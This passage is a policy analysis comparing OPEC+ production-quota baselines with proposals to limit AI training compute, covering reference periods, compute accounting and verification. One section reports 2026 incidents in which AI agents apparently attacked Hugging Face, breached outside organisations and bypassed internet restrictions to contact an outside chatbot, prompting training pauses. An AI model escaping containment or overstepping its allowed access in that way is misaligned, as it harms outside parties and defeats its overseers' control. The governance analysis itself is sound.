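| Saudi Arabia | 11.000 | 11.500 | +76,000 b/d |
| Russia | 11.000 | 11.500 | +76,000 b/d |
| Kuwait | 2.809 | 2.959 | +38,000 b/d |
| Iraq | 4.653 | 4.803 | −19,000 b/d |
| Other 15 members | 11.223 | 11.223 | −349,000 b/d |

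Iraq's share fell even though its baseline rose, because the combined baseline rose faster. The group was increasing its output at the time, so members whose shares fell gave up part of a future increase rather than making new cuts. That probably made the compromise easier to accept.

The UAE had a reasonable complaint, since it was leaving a larger share of its capacity idle than Saudi Arabia was. But it had built some of that capacity while the limits were in force. The other members could reply that expansion after the cut-off creates no claim to a higher baseline, much as Bovens argues about late use of the atmosphere.

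### Angola's smaller quota

In June 2023 the UAE won another 200,000 b/d. At the same meeting, African members accepted lower targets for 2024 unless outside analysts found by November that they could produce more. Angola's provisional target was 1.28 million b/d, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ meeting postponement prompted by disagreements in estimates of Angola, Nigeria production*. The consultancies IHS, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy then estimated that Angola could produce 1.11 million b/d in 2024, and OPEC+ made that Angola's target.

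Angola rejected the figure and said it would produce 1.18 million, Energy Voice reported. In December it announced it was leaving OPEC. Its oil minister, Diamantino Azevedo, told state television that staying would force Angola to cut production, according to DW.

The two figures differed by only 70,000 b/d, but the new target was 40,000 b/d below what Angola was already producing, whereas the old one had not restricted its output at all. Angola had been unable to reach its quota since 2019, and its output had been falling since a peak of 2 million b/d in 2008, according to Oil and Gas Investor. Like a firm that had lost customers, it therefore had no strong claim to a baseline that reflected its old output.

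Still, a target set at a declining producer's current capacity leaves no room for output to recover. African producers feared that lower quotas would discourage investment in their oil industries. The three consultancies' estimates also reduced Nigeria's target to 1.5 million b/d, but the country was producing 1.53 million by May 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OPEC+ keeps November oil production unchanged at 31.01 million bpd* (2026).

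### Compliance and compensation

OPEC+ checks members' output against outside estimates and calculates compliance as the actual cut divided by the promised one. In June 2021 compliance was 112%, with OPEC members at 120% and their allies at 97%, according to an internal document quoted in Argus' *Opec+ strikes deal to raise output from August* (2021).

Total compliance can exceed 100% even when a member misses its target. Suppose two members each have a baseline of 100 and a target of 90. One can produce only 80 because its fields are declining, and the other produces 95. Together they cut 25 units when they promised 20, so compliance is 125%, although the second member made only half its promised cut.

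A member that exceeds its target is supposed to compensate by producing less than its target later. For example, it can offset four months at 90,000 b/d above target with eight months at 45,000 b/d below. S&P Global (2025) reported that in April 2025 seven countries submitted plans to compensate by 222,000 b/d that month and 378,000 b/d in May. It also noted that members had not honoured earlier plans. A separate S&P Global survey found that members with quotas exceeded them by a combined 171,000 b/d in April, down from 319,000 b/d in March. Iraq and Kazakhstan, the most persistent overproducers, cut output by only 20,000 and 30,000 b/d respectively.

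An overproducing member may come out ahead even if it compensates in full, because it sells the extra oil at once, gives up the same amount later and pays no interest or penalty. Between 15 January and 12 May 2025, the price of Brent crude fell from about $83 to $65 a barrel. A country that sold an extra barrel on the first date and gave one up on the second gained about $18, before production costs. It would have lost money if the price had risen. That risk is some deterrent, but only to a country that expects to make the later cuts.

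Compliance figures for 2026 are a poor measure of restraint because the Iran war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Most Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets in November. Rystad Energy expects the 17 members with quotas to produce about 32.3 million b/d in early 2027, against a combined target of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*.

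### Assessed capacity for 2027

In November 2025 OPEC+ approved a plan to base its 2027 baselines on each member's maximum sustainable capacity, the amount it could produce over the long term. Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, the Saudi energy minister, called this the "most transparent" way to determine production levels (Choukeir and Abdallah, 2025, *OPEC+ meeting's outcome a turning point, Saudi energy minister says*).

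The Dallas firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed most members' production capacity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). The plan assigned Russia and Venezuela, which are under sanctions, to a non-American firm. For Iran, Argus reported that OPEC+ would use average output from August to October 2026. Iran therefore knew its reference period eight months in advance and had an incentive to raise output during it, if the war allowed.

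The UAE left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, before the results were out. In a statement reproduced in Qazinform's *UAE announces decision to exit OPEC & OPEC+* (2026), it cited its "current and future capacity" and its national interest. Its political relations with Saudi Arabia had also deteriorated, so the baseline was probably not the only reason. Its output has since reached record levels. As in emissions trading, a producer that has grown well beyond its baseline has the most to gain by staying out.

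The departure left OPEC+ with 21 members. Iraq then threatened to leave too but withdrew the threat. In November it rejected the consultants' estimate of its capacity. The figures in the table come from Nairametrics, Asharq Al-Awsat, Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review*, Fakti's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity* and The Korea Times' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership amid capacity clash, sources say* (2026).

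| Figure for Iraq, autumn 2026 | Million b/d |
|---|---|
| Current quota | 4.431 |
| October output, OPEC's outside sources | 4.491 |
| October output, IEA | 4.6 |
| October output, Iraq's own report | Almost 4.9 |
| Capacity, IEA | 4.87 |
| Capacity, OPEC+ consultants | 4.92 |
| Capacity, Iraq | 5.2 |
| Quota Iraq asked for | 5.9 |

By its own account, Iraq exceeded its quota by more than 400,000 b/d in October. That would be a serious breach, but it would also support Iraq's claim to a higher capacity. The outside sources OPEC uses to judge compliance put the excess at 60,000 b/d. Iraq asked for a quota higher than the capacity it claims, so the request may have been an opening bid.

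If OPEC+ set targets 10% below capacity, the consultants' figure would give Iraq almost exactly its current quota. Iraq's own figure would give it about 250,000 b/d more. At late October's price of nearly $118 a barrel, the extra oil would bring in about $30 million a day.

On 29 November ministers adopted the assessment as the reference for 2027 baselines but allowed further talks with the consultants until the end of March. They put off decisions on output levels until 6 June 2027, unless they meet sooner. They did not publish the results for each country, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas*. The next day Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its membership after Saudi Arabia refused it a higher quota. Iraq denied this and called its position "purely technical", according to Srivastava's *Iraq Denies OPEC Exit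 Plan Amid Saudi Arabia Quota Dispute*.

### Past output or capacity

Setting baselines by production capacity removes much of the disadvantage of cutting output early. If a country can produce 100 units but holds its output at 80, its baseline is 100 no matter how long it has been holding back, and the administrator doesn't need to find a reference month from before the restraint began.

A baseline based on capacity protects countries that hold back output only if they keep the capacity to produce it. A country that decided not to develop a new field gets no credit, while one that developed the field and left it idle gets a higher baseline. The milk schemes would have had the same problem if they had counted barn space instead of milk.

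Capacity baselines also encourage members to build more than they need. Suppose two members can each produce 100 units and the group allows a total of 160, divided in proportion to capacity, so each may produce 80. If one builds another 20 units of capacity, its allowance rises to 87 and the other's falls to 73. If the second then does the same, both return to 80, but together they now have 80 idle units of capacity instead of 40. Some spare capacity is useful when a war or an accident interrupts supply, but this rule would reward members for building it whether or not anyone needed it.

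Past output is also easier to measure than capacity. Several agencies already estimate each member's production every month, whereas capacity estimates depend on judgements about wells, pipelines and planned investment. The Iran war has made those judgements harder by disrupting projects to expand capacity across the Middle East. Members also have an incentive to influence the estimates, and one of the most convincing ways to prove capacity is to produce at that level, even if that exceeds a quota.

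OPEC+ could discourage overbuilding by fixing capacity at a past date and ignoring anything members add later. Countries that had left wells idle would keep their credit. But a country that later expanded would have the same complaint as the UAE in 2021, and could also leave.

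## Proposals to limit AI training compute and the reference points they use

Training an AI model takes a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, so a limit on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), would slow AI development. These proposals are more like oil quotas than milk payments, because a developer would normally get no payment for training less, only the assurance that its competitors faced limits too.

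The usual reason for wanting a slowdown is safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies are on course to build systems smarter than humans at every cognitive task before anyone knows how to control them, and that such systems could cause human extinction. The paper is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger. AI researchers' opinions vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks.

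Compute is also easier to monitor than most other parts of AI research. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips made by only a few companies, so governments could trace who has them. But better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations, so any fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research as well.

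### One threshold for every training run

The MIRI researchers' draft agreement, which the US and China would lead, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The researchers chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model.

The upper threshold is well below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest language models at close to 10²⁷. A developer at that scale would have to make its next run 99.9% smaller, and DeepSeek would have to make its next run 75% smaller. A developer whose largest run had used 10²³ FLOP could, with approval, make its next run ten times larger.

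A compute limit on each training run applies the principle of equal allowances to individual runs rather than to a company's yearly total. Past compute has no effect on the limit, so no developer could gain by training more before the agreement began.

A developer that held back before the agreement could still be worse off than one that did not, because the agreement would preserve access to current, safe AI applications. Suppose two developers each planned a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. One finished a month before the agreement took effect, and the other postponed its run to do more safety tests. The first could keep selling its model if the authorities considered it safe, but the second could no longer do its run. A uniform limit on new runs would therefore have much the same effect on existing models as grandfathering, although it contains no historical baseline.

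### Shares of a company's current compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a different reference point. The US government would require each leading company to spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Setting the customer share at 100% would amount to a pause.

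The group would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. Safety research and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, so the proposal relies on publication to discourage misuse. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. To stop companies from using the customer share to improve their models, the government would bar them from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data. Auditors with extensive access to each company would check how it used its chips.

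The reference point here is the company's total compute at the time. A company with 1,000 units could use 50 for capabilities, while one with 2,000 could use 100. Pausing training for six months would not change a company's allowance if it kept its chips, but buying fewer chips would have reduced it. Similarly, OPEC+'s capacity baselines count a member's idle wells but not wells it has not drilled.

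The incentive to overbuild is probably weaker than in OPEC+. Of every 20 units of compute that a company added, only one could go towards capabilities. Fourteen would have to serve customers, so the company would need enough customer demand to use them.

The rule would also require much larger adjustments from some developers than from others. A company that already used 65% of its compute to serve customers would need to raise that share only slightly, while a research laboratory with no products would have to find customers for 70% of its compute. A company that had restrained itself early, by moving chips from training to serving customers, would have less left to change but would get no larger allowance for it.

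AI Futures Project proposes another rule based on dates: companies could use a model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that paused training for three months would be affected nine months later, when it would go three months without a newer model of its own becoming eligible for research.

The authors regard compute shares as an imperfect way to reduce risk. A constant percentage would gain most of its extra time while models were still relatively weak, but they think the time would be more valuable later. Ideally, they would limit risk itself, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. But a hostile government could use those estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are safer in this respect because they apply equally to every leading company.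 A cap based on each company's own past would lose some of this advantage if officials could adjust individual baselines.

All of these rules assume government enforcement, although the authors think that a voluntary version might be feasible.

### Permits for sale

The AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, describes how the US and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group puts the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

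Under the plan, countries would cap their total production of compute and robots. Governments would auction permits to build either one, and companies could trade them, according to the plan's description as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would limit the supply of chips but would not cap individual training runs. Other parts of the plan limit AI capabilities directly, including a near-total pause in their growth around 2035.

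An auction of compute permits needs no baseline for individual companies. Every company would pay the same price for its next permit, however many chips it had already bought. As with a carbon tax, a company that needed less compute would save money by buying fewer permits, and no one would have to prove why it needed less.

However, companies would keep the chips they already had and need permits only for new capacity. The advantage this gives existing owners would fade quickly if the total grew as fast as the plan allows. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the LessWrong forum, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year. If the stock of chips grew at that rate, the chips in use at the start would make up a quarter of the total after one year and a sixteenth after two.

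Selling the permits also determines who benefits from scarcity. Growiec and colleagues treat the sale as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a universal basic income. If permits were free and based on past use, the companies would keep the permits' value. The reviewer quotes a price of around $200,000 per robot permit in 2032, when the US cap would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. These figures come from a fictional scenario, but they illustrate how much free permits might be worth.

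Séb Krier, who once worked for the UK government, objects to these "state-administered scarcity rents" and to giving officials the power to cap compute worldwide. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that private companies would still develop AI, that more of them would reach the frontier, and that the public could inspect the evidence behind regulators' decisions. These points address the concentration of power better than the rents, because any binding cap makes permits scarce and someone has to receive their value.

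Auctions between companies also don't settle each country's share. If each country could expand fourfold from its present level, its recent past would become its baseline, and a country that started with half as much as another would still have half as much. The reviewer expects the US to object to robot caps based on what each country has when it signs, because China has more robots. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, but the reviewer sees no obvious compromise that both countries could agree on. American companies are ahead in AI chips, so the US might prefer chip caps based on what each country already has.

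### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal comes closest to the historical baselines in milk and emissions schemes, but it would limit inference rather than training, by capping the power that large companies use each year to run models for consumers. They reject a cap on all AI computation as harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They aim to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete.

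They give the standard formula for grandfathering as

*A* = *γH*

where *A* is a company's allowance, *H* is its historical use and *γ* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. They prefer benchmarking, partly because they think it gives companies more reason to invest in efficient technology. Their formula for it is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

where *O* is the company's output, *B* is a standard amount of power per unit of output, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1.

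Bornstein and Bedi define *O* for an AI company as the number of FLOP it uses, whereas for a steel company it would be tonnes of steel. Their benchmark therefore corrects for how efficiently a company computes but not for how much it computes.

In the table below, companies A and B are equally efficient, but A has limited its computation. Company C computes as much as B with 20% less energy. The scaling factor is 0.9, and the benchmark is 90% of the energy that A and B use per FLOP.

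| Company | Past computation | Energy per unit | Computation allowed under grandfathering | Computation allowed under benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1.0 | 72 | 72 |
| B | 100 | 1.0 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 100 | 0.8 | 90 | 112.5 |

Benchmarking rewards C for its efficiency but gives A the same low allowance as grandfathering does. A regulator could correct this by setting A's adjustment factor at 1.25, which would raise its allowance to 90. Bornstein and Bedi suggest using the factor for other purposes, such as rewarding clean energy and penalising companies that broke the rules the year before.

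They also derive how much computation a company would choose. In their model, the loss from a model's errors falls as the company uses more FLOP, *x*, and equals 1/*xᵏ*. Each FLOP costs *a*, and the company can sell an unused allowance for *b*. Without a scheme, it chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1))

With tradable allowances, the company gives up an allowance it could have sold for each FLOP it uses. This raises its effective price per FLOP from *a* to *a* + *b*, so it uses less compute. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, its use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

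This result assumes a fixed allowance for a single year. But Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU's emissions scheme measures output over a rolling two-year average. If AI allowances worked the same way, using one more FLOP this year would raise the company's allowance in each of the next two years. For A or B, the increase would be 0.45 each year, or 0.9 in total. Ignoring interest, the company would recover nine-tenths of the price it gave up by not selling the allowance. The net cost of a FLOP would be *a* + 0.1*b*, and use would fall only to about 9.5 units. This ratchet effect would remove most of companies' reason to run fewer operations, though they would still have good reason to save energy on each one.

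One could adapt the grandfathering formula to training by letting *H* stand for the compute a developer used to train models in some past period. None of the proposals above does this, so a training cap based on a developer's own past compute is a hypothetical design that combines Bornstein and Bedi's formula with the safety aims of the other proposals.

### Restraint in 2026

Such a baseline might capture several pauses that companies made in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that its agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path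 to Astra* (2026) says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also found that its models had breached outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports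 that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The companies defined these pauses by type of work and did not commit to a specific cut in compute. A short pause may also only postpone training. If OpenAI made up its delayed August run before the end of the year, its total compute use for 2026 would be the same as without the delay. There would be no reduction against an annual baseline, even though there could be a large one against a baseline for August alone.

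The companies' claim to credit is also mixed. They chose to stop work and accepted the delay, unlike a chemical company whose emissions fell because it lost customers. But they were responding to failures in their own systems, as a factory does when it shuts down after an accident. A rival that had avoided such incidents by training more slowly and carefully might deserve more credit, even if it never announced a pause.

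### What companies and governments have agreed

The public commitments of 2026 address how to slow AI development more than how much to slow it. In July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* open letter. In a passage quoted by AI Futures Project, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools could enforce a limit, but the request does not set one.

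On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. None of these three steps is itself a compute cap. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Coordinating pace would come closer to a cap, but competition law may restrict what rival companies can agree to.

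On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and these commitments do not include a limit on training compute. An external auditor could eventually verify such a limit, but the companies would first have to agree on what to measure it against.

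## Applying a historical reference period to training compute

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each use 100 units of training compute a month. During the reference year, A stops training for two months to fix a safety problem, then resumes at the same rate. Its monthly average for the year falls to 83.3 units, while B's stays at 100. If a voluntary scheme caps each developer at 10% below its baseline, A may use 75 units a month and B may use 90.

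A must train 25% less than it did before the pause, and B only 10% less. A lost 200 units during the pause, and it loses another 15 units a month because of its lower baseline. After a little more than 13 months under the cap, A has lost more from its baseline than from its pause.

### Four ways to protect a pause

The administrator could leave the paused months out of the average, use each developer's best ten months, choose a reference year that ended before the first pause, or give every developer the same cap. All four can restore A's cap to 90. But they give A different caps if it makes up the lost work by training at 120 units a month for the other ten months, and so uses 1,200 units over the year, the same as B.

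| Rule | B's cap | A's cap if it only pauses | A's cap if it also catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-year average | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Leave out paused months | 90 | 90 | 108 |
| Best ten months | 90 | 90 | 108 |
| Year before the first pause | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Uniform cap | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Leaving out paused months would encourage developers to postpone training and claim the delay as restraint. If A catches up after its pause, this method gives it a cap 20% higher than B's, although both used the same amount of compute. One fix is to use the higher of A's whole-year average and its average before the pause, which gives it a baseline of 100 whether or not it catches up. Developers would also be tempted to describe ordinary gaps as pauses, since training can slow down between major runs or when new chips arrive late. The administrator would therefore need notice of a pause before it began.

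Using the best ten months avoids arguments about motive, but it favours developers whose use is uneven. A developer that trains at 150 units for six months and 50 for the other six uses as much compute as B over the year, but its best ten months average 110, so its cap is 99. Developers who knew the rule in advance could bunch their training to get this advantage.

Using a year that ended before the first pause would invite disputes over which pause came first, since almost any developer could point to an earlier run that it delayed. One year may also be a poor sample. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the time developers spend training the most advanced language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and could reach nine months by around 2027. Suppose a developer alternates nine months of heavy training at 150 units with nine months of lighter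 work at 50. Its long-run average is 100, but its baseline is 125 if the reference year contains the whole heavy phase and 75 if it contains the whole light phase. The timing of the reference year could therefore affect a baseline more than A's two-month pause.

A uniform cap does not depend on past use, so it gives small developers room to expand and large ones a reason to divide their training among subsidiaries. If a third developer used 30 units a month, a cap of 90 would let it triple its use. The three could then use 270 units between them, compared with 230 before the scheme. To cut the total by 10%, the administrator would have to set the cap at 69, and A and B might refuse to join.

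### Baselines when use is growing

So far each developer's normal use has been constant, which is unrealistic for AI. If use grows steadily by a factor of *g* over the reference year, the year's average as a fraction of the final rate is

(*g* − 1) / (*g* ln *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 50% if use grows fivefold and 72% if it doubles. The table compares two developers that both start the year at 20 units a month.

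| Growth over the year | Final monthly use | Baseline | Cap at 10% below baseline | Cut from final use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 100 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 55% |
| Twofold | 40 | 28.9 | 26.0 | 35% |

The faster grower has to make a larger percentage cut but still gets a much larger cap. If the slower grower had held back for safety, it would have reason to complain about its lower cap. If the two had instead finished the year at the same rate of 100, the slower grower would have had the higher average and the larger cap, at 64.9 units.

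The fivefold figure is realistic for individual models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Another Epoch AI page gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth in that range would put the year's average between 47% and 54% of the final rate.

One company's total compute use may grow at a different rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, but OpenAI also used that capacity to serve customers. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by 2.5 times a year. If a developer's training compute grew at that rate, its average over a year would be 65% of its rate at the end of that year.

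Growth also makes the timing of a pause important. Suppose A's use is growing fivefold a year, and after a two-month pause it returns to the level it would have reached anyway. A pause at the start of the reference year lowers A's average by 8%, while one at the end lowers it by 29%. Leaving the paused months out of the average would overcorrect for the early pause, giving A a baseline 11% higher than if it had never paused. After the late pause, A's baseline would still be 15% too low. It would be better to estimate the missing months from A's use before and after them.

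An older reference year can require impractically large cuts. If the reference year ended six months before the cap took effect, a 10% reduction from baseline would require a developer growing fivefold a year to cut its current use by 80%, and one growing twofold to cut by 54%. The administrator could avoid this by setting the total separately and using the old figures only to divide it. In the example in the table, a total 10% below the two developers' current use would require the faster grower to cut by 29% and let the slower one expand by 64%. That expansion would be generous if the slower developer had grown slowly only because it lacked customers.

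### Deciding what to count

The scheme also has to define training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that there was no standard way to measure it. They recommended counting only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, partly because later fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. A recital in the EU AI Act uses a broader definition that includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

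Counting only pre-training has since become harder to defend. Reinforcement learning now uses much more compute than it did, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused this kind of training in August 2026. A pre-training baseline would not penalise the companies for those pauses, but a pre-training cap would leave reinforcement learning unlimited. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement closes this gap by setting a separate threshold for post-training.

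The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends counting every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision. It excludes discarded versions of a model and calculations that developers repeat only to save memory. Developers may calculate the total from a model's design, or estimate it by multiplying the number of days their chips ran by the chips' maximum speed.

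The forum wrote these rules to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and applying them to a cap based on past use would create loopholes. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the maximum is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 35% of full speed, the chips perform 9.1 × 10²⁴. A developer that used the first figure for its baseline and the second for its later reports could almost triple its training compute without exceeding its baseline.

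Even the forum's allowance for small errors, which permits approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring certain minor calculations, is large compared with a 10% cut. Suppose a developer counts everything in the reference year and gets a baseline of 100. In a later year it leaves out 5% of its operations and reports 90, when it has used 94.7. Its real cut is 5.3%, about half of what it promised. The scheme would therefore need to require the same method in both years.

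Excluding discarded versions is a bigger problem, because most research compute doesn't go into final models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. Still, a cap on the largest run would leave most research compute unrestricted, and developers could move chips from final runs to experiments.

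Counting all the compute a developer uses for research and development would prevent that. It would also automatically keep some pauses in training from lowering a developer's baseline. If A stopped training for two months but used the same chips for safety tests, its total would stay at 100 units a month. But the cap would then restrict safety research too, unless the scheme exempted it and auditors could separate it from other work.

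Artificial training data complicates any definition of training compute. A developer can use a large model to write data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to generate that data. AI Futures Project warns that companies could stockpile data during a pause and train on it afterwards. If the scheme doesn't count data generation, a developer could report zero training for two months while preparing at full speed for its next run.

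Outsiders can't settle these questions with public information, because companies publish so little about their most advanced models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch's estimates of companies' total computing capacity are also very uncertain. Its 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Iraq and OPEC+ are disputing capacity estimates that differ by about 6%, so AI developers would have far more to argue about unless they opened their records.

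### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Even accurate records would not show why a developer used little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the model before it. It did so because, from about September 2024, developers had found ways to get much more out of post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and not because it had decided to slow down. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could get similar performance with the same post-training budget and only $20 million of pre-training.

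OpenAI could have used those methods on a larger model, but that would have taken more time, experiments and data. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller model because of pressure from rivals. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A baseline that counted only the largest final run could have made OpenAI look restrained while it was expanding its research. If the scheme tried to compensate developers for unusually low compute use, OpenAI might have received credit for releasing a product faster. A documented pause is better evidence of restraint than a low total because it shows which work a developer could have done and chose not to do.

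### How better algorithms weaken a cap

Better algorithms would also make a fixed compute cap less restrictive, probably quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by two to six times a year. At those rates, the gains would make up for a 10% cut in compute within three to eight weeks. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer capped at 90 units of compute could, after one year, do work that would originally have needed 270.

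Estimates of this growth vary widely. Direct comparisons of models in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method quite unreliable.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that over a decade, efficiency improved about 3,360-fold for large models (about 2.3-fold a year) but perhaps only 20-fold for very small ones (about 1.35-fold a year). A cap that kept training runs small might therefore slow algorithmic progress as well, and smaller developers would gain less from better algorithms than larger ones.

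If efficiency triples every year, the administrator would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year to keep it equally strict. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest regular reviews by an expert panel, which could lower a compute threshold when a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. For individual caps, the panel would do better to apply one rate to everyone. Lowering each developer's cap according to its own discoveries would create a ratchet effect, giving developers a reason to hide their improvements. Even a common rate would be hard on a small developer whose algorithms were improving more slowly.

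### Developers without a history

A developer that began training after the reference year has a baseline of zero, like the American farmers who started selling milk after 1982. It can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Epoch AI reports that most AI compute is probably outside the leading laboratories, so a newcomer may be able to rent chips. If members held back while outsiders kept training, the scheme would eventually shift AI development to companies that had not joined.

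A compulsory scheme would have the opposite problem, because newcomers would need allowances from established companies, which would have received theirs free for having trained so much. A company that had waited to train until it had better safeguards would get no allowance. This would conflict with one of the tests proposed by the think tank IFP, that near-term AI policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

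The administrator could exempt developers below a certain size, but some would then divide their work to stay below it. The administrator could also reserve allowances for newcomers. Reserving 5% of the 180 units that A and B may use would take 4.5 units from each and give newcomers nine to share. That would support a small research company, but not a serious competitor to A or B.

### Checking past and present use

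OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so cloud companies have records of what they used, which provide some of the evidence that a historical baseline requires. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate and report each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the time they were active. Providers would support these reports with billing and usage records. They would also have to share information, because a customer could spread its work among several providers.

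Old bills for rented chips are hard to inflate after the fact, but they may not show whether a developer used the chips to train a model or serve customers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips, so there may be no independent bills to inspect.

Most other methods check current activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes monitoring for the sustained, high power use typical of large training runs. But climate simulations and other scientific work can look similar, and the paper found no published false-alarm rate. Software that classifies chip activity also becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across providers. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it involves a lot of inference, which chips also do for customers.

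*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used. It would not detect chips that a developer had failed to declare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that small, secret data centres could go undetected, and that developers could also use them to work on better algorithms.

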